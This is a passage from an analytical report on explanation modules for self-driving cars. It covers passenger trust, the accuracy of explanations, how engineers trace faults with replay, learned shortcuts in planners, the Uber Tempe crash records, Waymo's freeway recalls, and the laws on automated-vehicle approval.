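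There is some evidence that this would work commercially. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believed the system even when it was wrong. The online study of CW-Net found a large change in people's beliefs but did not test whether false explanations would have changed them as much.

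Accurate detail may also reassure passengers less than silence when the detail is most needed. *Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared three levels of explanation in four driving situations. In situations that people saw as low-risk, explanations that gave causes produced the most trust and silence the least. In high-risk situations the order reversed. A company that wanted only to maximise trust would therefore explain ordinary manoeuvres and stay quiet after a near miss, which is the opposite of what Deng and He's interviewees wanted.

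### How often a ride would contain a mistake

Suppose a module gives 20 explanations during a ride, each has a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a car gives 20 explanations per ride and each has a 95% chance of being right, it will make one mistake per ride on average. Raising accuracy to 99% cuts the chance of any mistake during a ride to 18%, and getting it down to 5% would take about 99.7% accuracy. Giving fewer explanations is an easier way to reduce the risk. With three per ride, 95% accuracy leaves a 14% chance of a mistake.

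A single harmless mistake may not matter much. On the Oxford ride with 1 error in 22 explanations, people felt about as safe as they did with vague explanations, but the error was only about the type of vehicle. An announcement that the car is turning left when it is going straight on would probably make passengers feel less safe.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, because fog or a dirty camera can affect a whole ride. Suppose nine rides in ten have no errors, and half the explanations on the tenth are wrong. Overall accuracy is still 95%, but only about 10% of rides now contain a mistake, and each of those contains around ten. Those rides would resemble the most worrying one in the Oxford study. A team should therefore report errors per ride as well as overall accuracy, and the module should stop giving specific explanations when its recent ones keep failing their checks.

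A team also has to state whether the 95% refers to describing the scene correctly or to naming the real cause. If 95% of explanations describe the scene correctly and 80% of those also name the real cause, only 76% of all explanations do both.

### When to explain and how much to show

Passengers seem to trust the car more when it explains an action beforehand than when it explains it afterwards. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared the two in a driving simulator. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told DBusiness that explanations promoted trust only if they came before the action (*Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*). If an accident has blocked the road ahead, for example, the car should announce the detour before taking it. Participants could take control, but none did (Research Live, *Put your trust in an automated car*). Robert added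 that the car never drove unsafely, so the result may not apply to frightening manoeuvres.

Explaining in advance is also less accurate, because the planner may drop a stop that the module has already announced, as the results for Commit2Drive suggest. Route changes are safer to announce early because the planner usually keeps them for longer. An emergency stop leaves no time for an announcement, so the explanation has to come afterwards, when it can still help passengers even if it doesn't raise their trust.

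In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested the content and timing of explanations on real roads. They found that matching explanations to the traffic risk improved passengers' experience without increasing their mental workload. *TimelyTale*, by Kim, Hwang and colleagues, describes a dataset the same group has since collected for studying when passengers want explanations. This work supports a module that is usually quiet and explains more when something unusual happens.

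Showing more information on the screen makes less difference than designers might hope. Tanevska and colleagues showed 206 licensed drivers still images and written descriptions of two situations. In one, another car cut in on a motorway. In the other, the car slowed on an empty suburban street because of a school hidden behind trees. Half the participants saw only a navigation display and the car's speed, while the rest saw everything the car was processing and its recommended action.

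The researchers compared every person in one group with every person in the other. Their statistic is the share of pairs in which the better-informed person gave the higher rating, minus the share in which that person gave the lower one. Zero means no difference, and 1 means the better-informed person always rated higher. The largest effect of information on comfort was 0.278, when the car slowed for the hidden school. Without ties, that would mean the better-informed person felt more comfortable in 64% of pairs. Average trust in the motorway situation differed by only 0.171. The situation itself affected comfort far more, with differences of 0.611 and 0.749 between the motorway and the suburb.

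Participants also chose what they would do, from letting the car drive to taking the wheel. More information made no significant difference to their choices in five of the six scenes. The exception was again the unexplained slowing, where people with less information were more inclined to step in. So the extra information helped most when people could see no reason for what the car did. The study cannot show how people would behave in a moving car.

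In a simulator experiment in Nanjing, Li and colleagues recorded whether 29 people pressed the brake during three rides of up to three minutes each. One ride had no display, another showed speed and navigation, and the third added the planned path on the windscreen and the car's sensor views. About 38% of participants braked at least once with the first two set-ups, compared with 28% with the fullest display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

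The study's other results are hard to use. According to its summary, the fullest display increased perceived usefulness by 28.5%. But in the detailed results, average usefulness ratings were 3.1 with no display, 4.3 with the standard one and 3.6 with the fullest, so the standard display was rated highest. The researchers also interpret smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental workload, but pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the fullest display put more on the screens. This experiment isn't a sound basis for choosing a display.

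### Passengers and drivers who may have to take over

Many studies of explanations involve drivers who can or must take control, so their results don't transfer directly to robotaxi passengers. In an early simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, summarised by Tanevska and colleagues, the car braked automatically. Messages about what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving, while messages about why, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving and were preferred by drivers. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

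That last result supports giving drivers both messages, since safer driving is worth some discomfort. A passenger who cannot drive gets the discomfort without the benefit. In the Oxford study, the wish to take over was strongest on the ride with the most errors. That wish might have led a driver to pay closer attention or take over in time, but for someone without a steering wheel it is only distressing, unless the car offers something else to do.

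More detail can also hinder a driver. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang studied 39 people in a simulated car that could drive itself but required them to be ready to take over. They preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards on the road. Choosing a display based only on user satisfaction could therefore lead to slower reactions.

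Explaining a takeover after requesting it has a different benefit. *Look Who's Talking Now* describes a 2018 study in which such explanations did not significantly increase trust but did make drivers feel that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. That understanding could be useful on the next drive, but it is not evidence that the drivers took over faster or more safely.

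The form of an explanation matters as well as its length. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) tested an automated coach that taught 41 people to drive on a simulated racetrack. How much they improved depended on the type of information and whether it was spoken or visual, and the researchers attribute this partly to overload. The participants were trying to learn, unlike most passengers, so the study provides little evidence about how much a robotaxi should explain. However, it suggests showing positions on the road in a picture and giving short reasons in speech.

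The invented messages below show how the same event might call for different wording.

| Event | Passenger with no controls | Driver who must take over |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks close the lane in 400 metres | "We're taking another route because of roadworks. It adds three minutes." | "Lane closed ahead. Take the wheel now." |
| The car brakes hard | "We braked hard. There was a cyclist ahead. The car is now driving normally." | A tone and a marker on the cyclist, with the details after the drive |
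| The car cannot get past an obstruction | "We're stuck behind a parked van. Support is looking at it. You can also end the ride here." | "Take over to pass the parked van." |

The second message mentions the cyclist without claiming that the cyclist caused the braking, but many passengers will infer that anyway. If a comprehension test shows that they do, the module should mention the cyclist only when there is evidence that the cyclist was the cause, and otherwise report that the cause is not yet known.

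### Design rules

The evidence comes mostly from simulators, videos and still images, and much of it concerns young people or licensed drivers. It still supports some rules for a passenger module.

1. Get the action right before attempting a reason. In the video study, a wrong action on top of a wrong reason reduced every rating further, and the module can read the action from the current trajectory.
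2. Match the wording to the car's confidence. "Cyclist" is appropriate when the detector is sure, and "something in the road" when it isn't. Vagueness then gives the passenger information about the car, whereas calling everything a "vehicle" hides its mistakes. Engineers should always get the specific version.
3. Explain few events without being asked. Hard braking, long stops and changes of route are good candidates, and the screen can show the rest to anyone who wants to look.
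4. Announce planned changes in advance, but only once the plan has settled.
5. Don't answer a question about a particular event with a general statement about safety. If the module has no tested reason, it should admit that and offer whatever facts it has.
6. Offer an action with any worrying message, such as pulling over or calling support. Requests to stop should work from a button, without a language model having to interpret them.
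7. Test for calibration before launch. One group of riders could get no messages, a second general reassurance, a third accurate explanations, and a fourth explanations taken from a different ride. Each group should experience both a reliable and an unreliable simulated car. The explanations are useful if riders ask to pull over more often in the unreliable car and no more often in the reliable one. If the reassurance raises trust in both cars equally, the company has measured its effect as advertising.

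## Taking a passenger's question through to an engineering fix

A passenger's complaint may be the first sign of a fault in the driving software, and engineers then have to find the cause.

Suppose a passenger writes in the app, "The car braked hard for a cone and then cut into the left lane." The engineers match the report to the log, read the reason the module gave, and rerun the scene without the supposed cause. They then trace the fault to a component, change that component, test the change on old scenes, and reply to the passenger. The figures for this ride are invented.

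### Matching the report to the log

Reports seldom give an accurate time. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes fault-finding for Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where the time in a fault report can be several minutes late but the analysis needs a window of a few seconds. The system, a group of language-model agents with ordinary search tools, looks in the log for the last moment of normal operation and the first error. Hard braking is easy to find this way, but an odd lane change may leave no error because the software carried out its plan. The app should therefore stamp each report with the time from the vehicle's own clock.

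The passenger's sentence also mixes an observation (the car braked near a cone) with a theory (the cone was the reason). Seegers and colleagues separate the two. In one of their cases, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and on some repeat runs drove onto it. The person reporting the fault had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the software searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded the limit, the search switched off and the software missed the edge. A single agent that read the reporter's theory followed it and missed the fault, while an agent that received only the observations found it.

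Reporters' theories are still worth keeping. In another case, the only agent to find the right cause was the one assigned to test the reporter's theory.

The module's explanation, "slowing for a cone", is also a theory. Its match with the passenger's explanation is weak evidence that it is correct, since both may be based on there being a cone in view.

### What the vehicle has to record

Each step depends on data that the team cannot recover later.

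| Step | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Match the report | The passenger's exact words, the ride and the time on the vehicle's clock |
| Read the module's reason | The sentence, the data behind it, and whether it came before or after the plan |
| Rerun the scene | Raw sensor data from before the event, recent motion, route instruction, map version, software version and random seeds |
| Trace the component | Detected objects, predicted paths, candidate trajectories, the final command and the component that issued it |
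| Test the fix | Old scenes, each with a note of what the car should do |
| Answer the passenger | The test results, linked to the original report |

A few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of data, so a team will want to keep only extracts. Seegers and colleagues warn that their extraction picks out unusual values, so it can miss a message that never arrived or a wrong value within the normal range. It is safest to keep the raw data for every reported event.

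### Removing the supposed cause

The engineer tests whether the cone caused the braking by re-simulating the scene. The car brakes hard in 36 of 40 replays of the original scene, and in 35 with the cone removed. The cone is therefore not the cause, just as it was not in the CW-Net road test.

The cone is not the main cause of the braking, but it could still have a small effect. The braking rates are 90% and 87.5%, and with only 40 replays of each version, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −11 to +16 percentage points. About 300 replays of each version would narrow the range to roughly five points either side, but something else clearly makes the car brake, so the engineer has better uses for the computer time.

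The replays differ because of random noise in the planner and small differences in message timing. Engineers need to know how much the plan varies on its own before attributing a change to an object's removal. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this for PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. At the 99th percentile, reordering the list changed the planned speed by 2 metres a second and the path by 1.5 metres. They counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than that. The rule prevents false alarms, but it also dismisses an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres a second.

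For a planner that uses cameras, someone has to erase the object from every view in every frame. Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 image masks, which people checked and corrected, to remove 157 objects for one model.

After ruling out the cone, the engineer removes the other objects one at a time, then changes what each part of the software reports about the most likely cause. This car's software has separate prediction and planning stages.

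| Change to the scene or the software's data | Replays with hard braking |
|---|---|
| None | 36 of 40 |
| Cone removed | 35 of 40 |
| Parked car across the road removed | 36 of 40 |
| Parked van removed | 7 of 40 |
| Van kept, its detected position and speed corrected by hand | 35 of 40 |
| Van kept, its predicted path replaced with "stays parked" | 6 of 40 |

The van matters, and the cone alone is seldom enough to make the car brake, since the car braked in only seven of the 40 replays that had the cone but not the van. When the car didn't brake, it also stayed in its lane, so the lane change needs no separate explanation.

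### Finding the faulty component

Correcting the van's detected position did not change the braking, so perception was probably not at fault. Replacing the van's predicted path stopped most of the braking, but the prediction step is at fault only if its forecast was unreasonable. If it gave an empty parked van an 80% chance of pulling out, the forecast was wrong. If it gave a 5% chance and the car still braked hard, the planner braked too hard for the risk. Engineers can tell these cases apart only if the log records the probability.

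*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) automates a similar test for simulated driving violations. Its tool reruns a collision without a component's faulty messages. If the collision no longer happens, that component's fault was a cause. When the planner is responsible, the tool also reports the first planned output that broke a driving rule.

The map needs a separate check, in which the engineer can compare the stored map with the street, then rerun the scene with the map corrected. If a neural network locates the car, the map may be stored inside the network. Zheng and colleagues built a locating network that also runs in reverse, showing engineers which laser measurements it predicts at a given place. Where the predictions don't match the real map, the team can collect more training data.

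Even in a staged system, tracing a fault is harder than in ordinary software. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that each component may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scene, and every output affects what the sensors pick up next. Tracing a fault in an end-to-end model is harder still, because the model may have no predicted path for the van that an engineer could replace. The engineer can show that the van affects the model's output but not which step went wrong. The repair usually means changing the training data.

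### How replay can mislead

In the simplest kind of replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Suppose a proposed fix makes the car brake where it originally kept going, slowing from 10 metres a second at 3 metres per second squared. In the recording, another car was 12 metres behind and held a steady 10 metres a second. In the replay, that car hits the braking car after 2.8 seconds, since ½ × 3 × 2.8² is about 12. A real driver would probably have braked, so the collision is an artefact of the replay.

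Replay can also hide danger, because a recorded driver who left room for the original lane change will leave the same room for a later, riskier one. The recorded camera images show the street only from the path the car took, so software has to generate the view once the simulated car leaves that path.

Simulated drivers who react to the car are an improvement, but the result then depends on how they react. An engineer can run the scene with cautious and aggressive drivers and distrust any conclusion that holds for only one kind. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, used simulation to work out which road users had influenced each other in 3,396 recorded scenes. An engineer could use these links to identify which recorded movements would no longer be believable if the car behaved differently.

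The result also depends on when the simulation restarts. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts it only one reaction time before the failure (1.2 seconds, or 12 steps of 0.1 seconds), because an earlier restart could change the whole run. When testing an explanation, however, a restart can also be too late. If the car has already begun to slow, its recent motion alone may make the planner keep slowing it, and removing the van will seem to have no effect. The engineer should therefore restart just before the first sign of braking. Comparing only the first new plan avoids the problem of other drivers' reactions, but it can't show whether the manoeuvre would have ended safely.

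### Learned shortcuts

Sometimes the cause is a learned shortcut, a cue that should not affect the driving but that accompanied the right action in the training data without causing it. The network in the earlier example, which slows for distant brake lights instead of a cone, has learned such a shortcut.

The best-known account of the problem in imitation learning is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). It describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to brake from recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other has the same view with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, nobody presses the brake to turn on the light, so the first network doesn't brake for a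 pedestrian and drives worse than the second, despite having more information.

They also cite an experiment in a realistic video game, where choosing a network by prediction score alone would have meant choosing the worse driver. A network that received the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the networks drove, the one with the past path covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but distance and the number of human interventions also showed that it drove worse.

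Shortcuts remain a problem in recent planners. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, by removing each road user from the model's internal list and measuring how far the plan moved. It compared this with a physical estimate of whether the road user could matter, based on position, speed and type. On average, road users that could matter moved the plan 9.5 times as much as those that could not. But in individual frames, a road user that could not matter sometimes moved the plan as much as one that could.

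Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the standard displacement error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so a team can't use these scores to tell whether a planner relies on such shortcuts. The audit can also be wrong, because it multiplies the physical estimate by the detector's confidence. A real cyclist detected with low confidence could get a low score, and the audit might then treat a sensible reaction to that cyclist as a shortcut.

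Nobody has a general fix. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert about cases where different subsets led to different actions. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrains the planner with an added module meant to remove misleading associations with the driving context. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) changes a planner's inputs to expose its shortcuts and argues for richer and less biased data. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known form of the problem has needed its own fix or costly help from an expert, and no specific fix has been shown to work on another form. One form is a network that learns from the speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped.

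### Testing the fix and answering the passenger

In the example, the log shows that the prediction step gave the van an 80% chance of pulling out, so the team retrains that step. The new version may have learned only the passenger's scene, so as well as replaying that scene, the team needs to test it on old scenes with parked vans, including some in which the van pulled out.

| Old scenes | Failure | Before the fix | After the fix |
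|---|---|---|---|
| 540 in which the van stayed parked | Needless hard braking | 120 | 20 |
| 60 in which the van pulled out | Late reaction | 2 | 9 |

The total number of failures falls from 122 to 29, but the team should reject this version, since a late reaction can cause a crash and needless braking usually doesn't. Even if a fix passes 300 independent scenes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 such scenes a week would fail about ten times each week.

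Waymo's recent trouble with closed motorway lanes shows that a problem can outlast an update. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 in which Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones. An update that reduces exposure to closed lanes may not correct how a car recognises them, so the original fault may remain. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

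Once a version passes, the passenger can get an answer: "Your car braked because it wrongly predicted that a parked van would pull out. The cone was not the main reason. We have corrected this in the latest software." This reply corrects both the module's original explanation and the passenger's theory.

### Whether explanations help engineers find faults

The clearest negative evidence concerns shortcuts that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers with a shortcut, from 1 (definitely not)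 to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Score for how much named concepts matter | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more wary, but only those who had both the warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Unwarned people who saw training examples gave a sound model a 3 as well, so some of the wariness was indiscriminate. In separate tests on medical and dog images, heat maps often highlighted a planted tag even when the model ignored it.

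These models were image classifiers, and an engineer with replay tools can do more than inspect images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. But *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) suggests that even when a method highlights a shortcut, the people using it might not make reliable decisions about the model.

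Many developers explain a planner by its attention weights, which set how strongly information from each object mixes into the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared these weights with the effect of removing each object, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. On straight single-lane roads, one common way of adding up the weights found 98.3% of the relevant objects. When two objects mattered at once, it found only about 48%. Even at its most selective setting, when it picked out a single object on a straight road, that object had affected the plan only 25–28% of the time. At one junction, it picked a car that was driving away and missed the one crossing the planner's path, so an engineer who trusted it would have investigated the wrong car.

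The Volvo study is closer to everyday fault-finding. In 10 of 12 past incidents, the group of agents named a file that the repair had changed, compared with 8 for a single agent. The group cost $8.69 per incident, and the single agent cost $0.94. Two engineers who knew the repairs then judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in 9 cases, the other in only 4. In three cases the agents found the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted their account of what had gone wrong.

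The agents' timelines of events did better than their explanations. In 8 of the 12 cases, both engineers judged that the timeline narrowed the search to the right area, including two cases in which they accepted no explanation. The engineers knew the answer, which probably made the timelines seem more helpful than they would have been at the start. The study also didn't measure whether engineers found faults faster, and research on that question is scarce. Shaw and colleagues found only 15 papers from January 2015 to February 2025 on debugging driving systems. They also cite an older study of ordinary software in which tools that ranked suspicious code did not always shorten repairs.

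### What a module adds to logs, replay and test suites

Engineers already have other ways to investigate a fault, and each has a different gap.

| Tool | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | What each component did and when | Which of those outputs mattered |
| Replay | Whether a given change alters the driving | Which change to try |
| Large test suite | How often the car fails, and whether a fix causes new failures | Why it fails |
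| Explanation module | A possible cause to try first, and a way to take questions from passengers | Whether the cause is right |

The module saves some work by giving the engineer an object to test first. With ten objects in the scene and 40 replays for each version, testing every object takes 440 replays, including 40 of the original scene. If the module picks the right object, 80 replays are enough to show that it matters. A wrong pick adds almost no work, because the engineer would have tested that object anyway. Retraining the car to handle cones without running the test first would be a more serious mistake.

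The module saves less work when replays take little effort, since a computer can test ten objects overnight. It saves more when removing each object requires image edits that someone must check by hand, or when the cause isn't an object and the module identifies something nobody would have listed. A team with a limited budget should build the log and the replay system first, because it can't check the module's reports without them.

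## Using explanations in crash investigation and safety approval

An engineer can act on an unproven explanation because a replay will soon show whether it was wrong. Investigators who must determine what led to a death and officials who decide whether a fleet may use a motorway need stronger evidence.

Crash investigators and safety regulators can draw on a record, an account of causes or a failure rate. A record shows what the vehicle sensed, computed and did, for example that it braked while its detector reported a van. An account of causes gives the reason, such as the prediction step wrongly forecasting that the van would pull out. A failure rate shows how often this happens, such as 20 needless stops in 540 drives past parked vans. Even a perfect record of one stop doesn't show how common such stops are, nor does a reliable failure rate explain them. An explanation module mainly supplies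 accounts of causes, which are the hardest of the three for outsiders to check.

### What the Tempe records showed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the driving system's data from Uber, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

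| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
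| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the wrong labels don't fully explain why the car kept going, since it should also brake for a bicycle crossing the road. The investigators found that whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

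The record also shows when it became too late for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, building up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a stop from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. The car covered that distance in 2.1 seconds at that speed, so it would have had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm.

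Outsiders can check this account because it rests on recorded values and known rules. The investigators also compared the data on the car's motion with separate data from modules built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. A re-simulation that changed only the rule about earlier positions would have tested the account further. Uber instead told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported. Uber had changed a great deal by then, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

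An end-to-end model might have had no labels to record. Investigators would have known that the car drove on, but not that its software kept losing track of her movement. They would have had to re-simulate the crash to look for the cause.

Even a good record has gaps and can mislead. The NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun to slow before the safety driver took the wheel. The investigators also found that visibility at the site was much better than it looks in the video from the car's cameras. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have reacted in time. But in a test at the site, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. A car going 45 mph takes nearly ten seconds to cover that distance.

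Much of the cause lay outside the planner, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the planner's choice would not have covered it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking also switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

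### California's freeway order

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to judge Waymo's future driving rather than a single crash. On 11 November 2026, it barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. He cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another that appeared to try to get round a police traffic break. He added that Waymo had already faced restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents on 18 May.

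The department relied on repeated failures and an unsuccessful repair. Its public statement gives no cause for the incursions, and it didn't need one to establish that they kept happening. It also wants evidence of performance from Waymo. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the company must show that its cars detect and respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and the other conditions they are designed for. The demand doesn't include explaining any individual car's decision.

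Waymo had already given an account of the earlier incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The report covers six events in Phoenix in April, and seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. According to Waymo, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

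Those are different faults. Engineers need to correct perception if the software failed to recognise the zone, or the planner if it recognised the zone and drove in anyway. They could tell which fault occurred by marking the closure by hand in a replay and checking whether the car still enters. The report doesn't specify which fault each of the seven cars had, and its field for describing the cause is blank. Waymo's update addressed both faults, and every driverless car had received it by 29 June.

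The update did not stop the incursions, which continued in November. Waymo's account could still be correct, because the later cars may have failed for a different reason.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then announced two recalls together. According to Rivers, the second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

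### What the law requires

Most rules on automated vehicles require records, tests and some form of safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several of these rules are changing, so developers should check which versions are in force before applying for approval.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The car must record events such as the system switching on, requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. Some entries carry a coded reason, such as a system failure, but the code doesn't explain a driving decision. Manufacturers must also pass tests and an audit of how they manage safety. A broader UN text on automated driving, which also covers driverless vehicles, adds a safety case and monitoring on the road.

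The EU approves fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers must document the design and its hazards, pass tests and audits, and report on safety once the vehicles are in use. The EU's General Safety Regulation also requires event data recorders in automated vehicles. Neither regulation requires the vehicle to explain individual decisions.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. Article 86 limits this right to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which don't include a car's planner. Article 2 leaves AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle largely to vehicle law, though the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 50 may separately apply to a voice assistant in the cabin. It requires the provider to make clear that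 people are dealing with an AI system, but not to explain the driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The safety principles used for authorisation must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Companies must supply safety information, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who can demand evidence after an incident to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. It contains no general duty to explain a vehicle's individual decisions. Much of the scheme depends on further regulations, and the government has been aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

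US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators have not approved driving software before it goes on the road. NHTSA acts mostly afterwards, when it can require companies to identify the causes of an incident. In one investigation, as Waymo's reply shows, NHTSA asked the company to identify the causal and contributing factors in each incident and to provide its own assessment and supporting evidence. In another, it required Waymo to add an explanation to any document that would not be clear on its own. Of all these rules, the federal requests come closest to requiring an explanation of single decisions. But they go to the company, whose engineers can spend days replaying an incident, so the explanation need not come from a module in the car.

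A recall can go ahead without a stated cause. The cause field is blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on Waymo cars that slowed for flooded lanes but might not stop. The same field is marked "NR" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on collisions with gates and chains.

California requires a permit for driverless cars, and its Vehicle Code requires them to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces stricter criteria for safety readiness and broader data reporting. An earlier proposal by the California DMV (2025) would have required makers of heavy driverless vehicles to submit evidence that the system posed no unreasonable risk and to explain why the evidence supported that claim. This explanation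 would have covered the argument for safety rather than the reasons for individual driving decisions, such as a lane change.

### Whether approval should depend on explanations

There is a reasonable case for demanding more than test results, because tests cover only the scenes that somebody chose. If a regulator knows why a car stops at a lane closed with cones, it can judge whether the car would also stop at one closed with barrels. Test results can also hide the fact that a car did the right thing for the wrong reason, like the test car that stopped for a cyclist only because its emergency brake activated.

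Opponents can reply that regulators can judge safety by measuring how often cars hurt people. States license human drivers without knowing how their brains choose a lane. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. If those figures are right, keeping the cars off the road for lack of an explanation would leave people with more dangerous drivers.

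Crash rates are least informative about rare events. If a fleet covers n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3/n. A paper from the California State Assembly credits Waymo with 61.5 million miles from 2023 onwards. Suppose nobody had died in a crash involving the cars over that distance. Then

upper limit = 3 / 61.5 million ≈ 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles.

The rate for all American roads is a little over one, so even driving that distance without a death would not show that the cars match human drivers on deaths. The cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to bring the limit down to one. Injuries are more common, so evidence about them builds up much sooner.

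Crash rates also miss dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Waymo says the recent encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so its crash rate did not change. A better measure is how often the cars enter a closure when they meet one. If they met 30,000 closures and entered none, the upper limit on that rate would be about one in 10,000, and a regulator could rely on that figure without knowing how the planner works.

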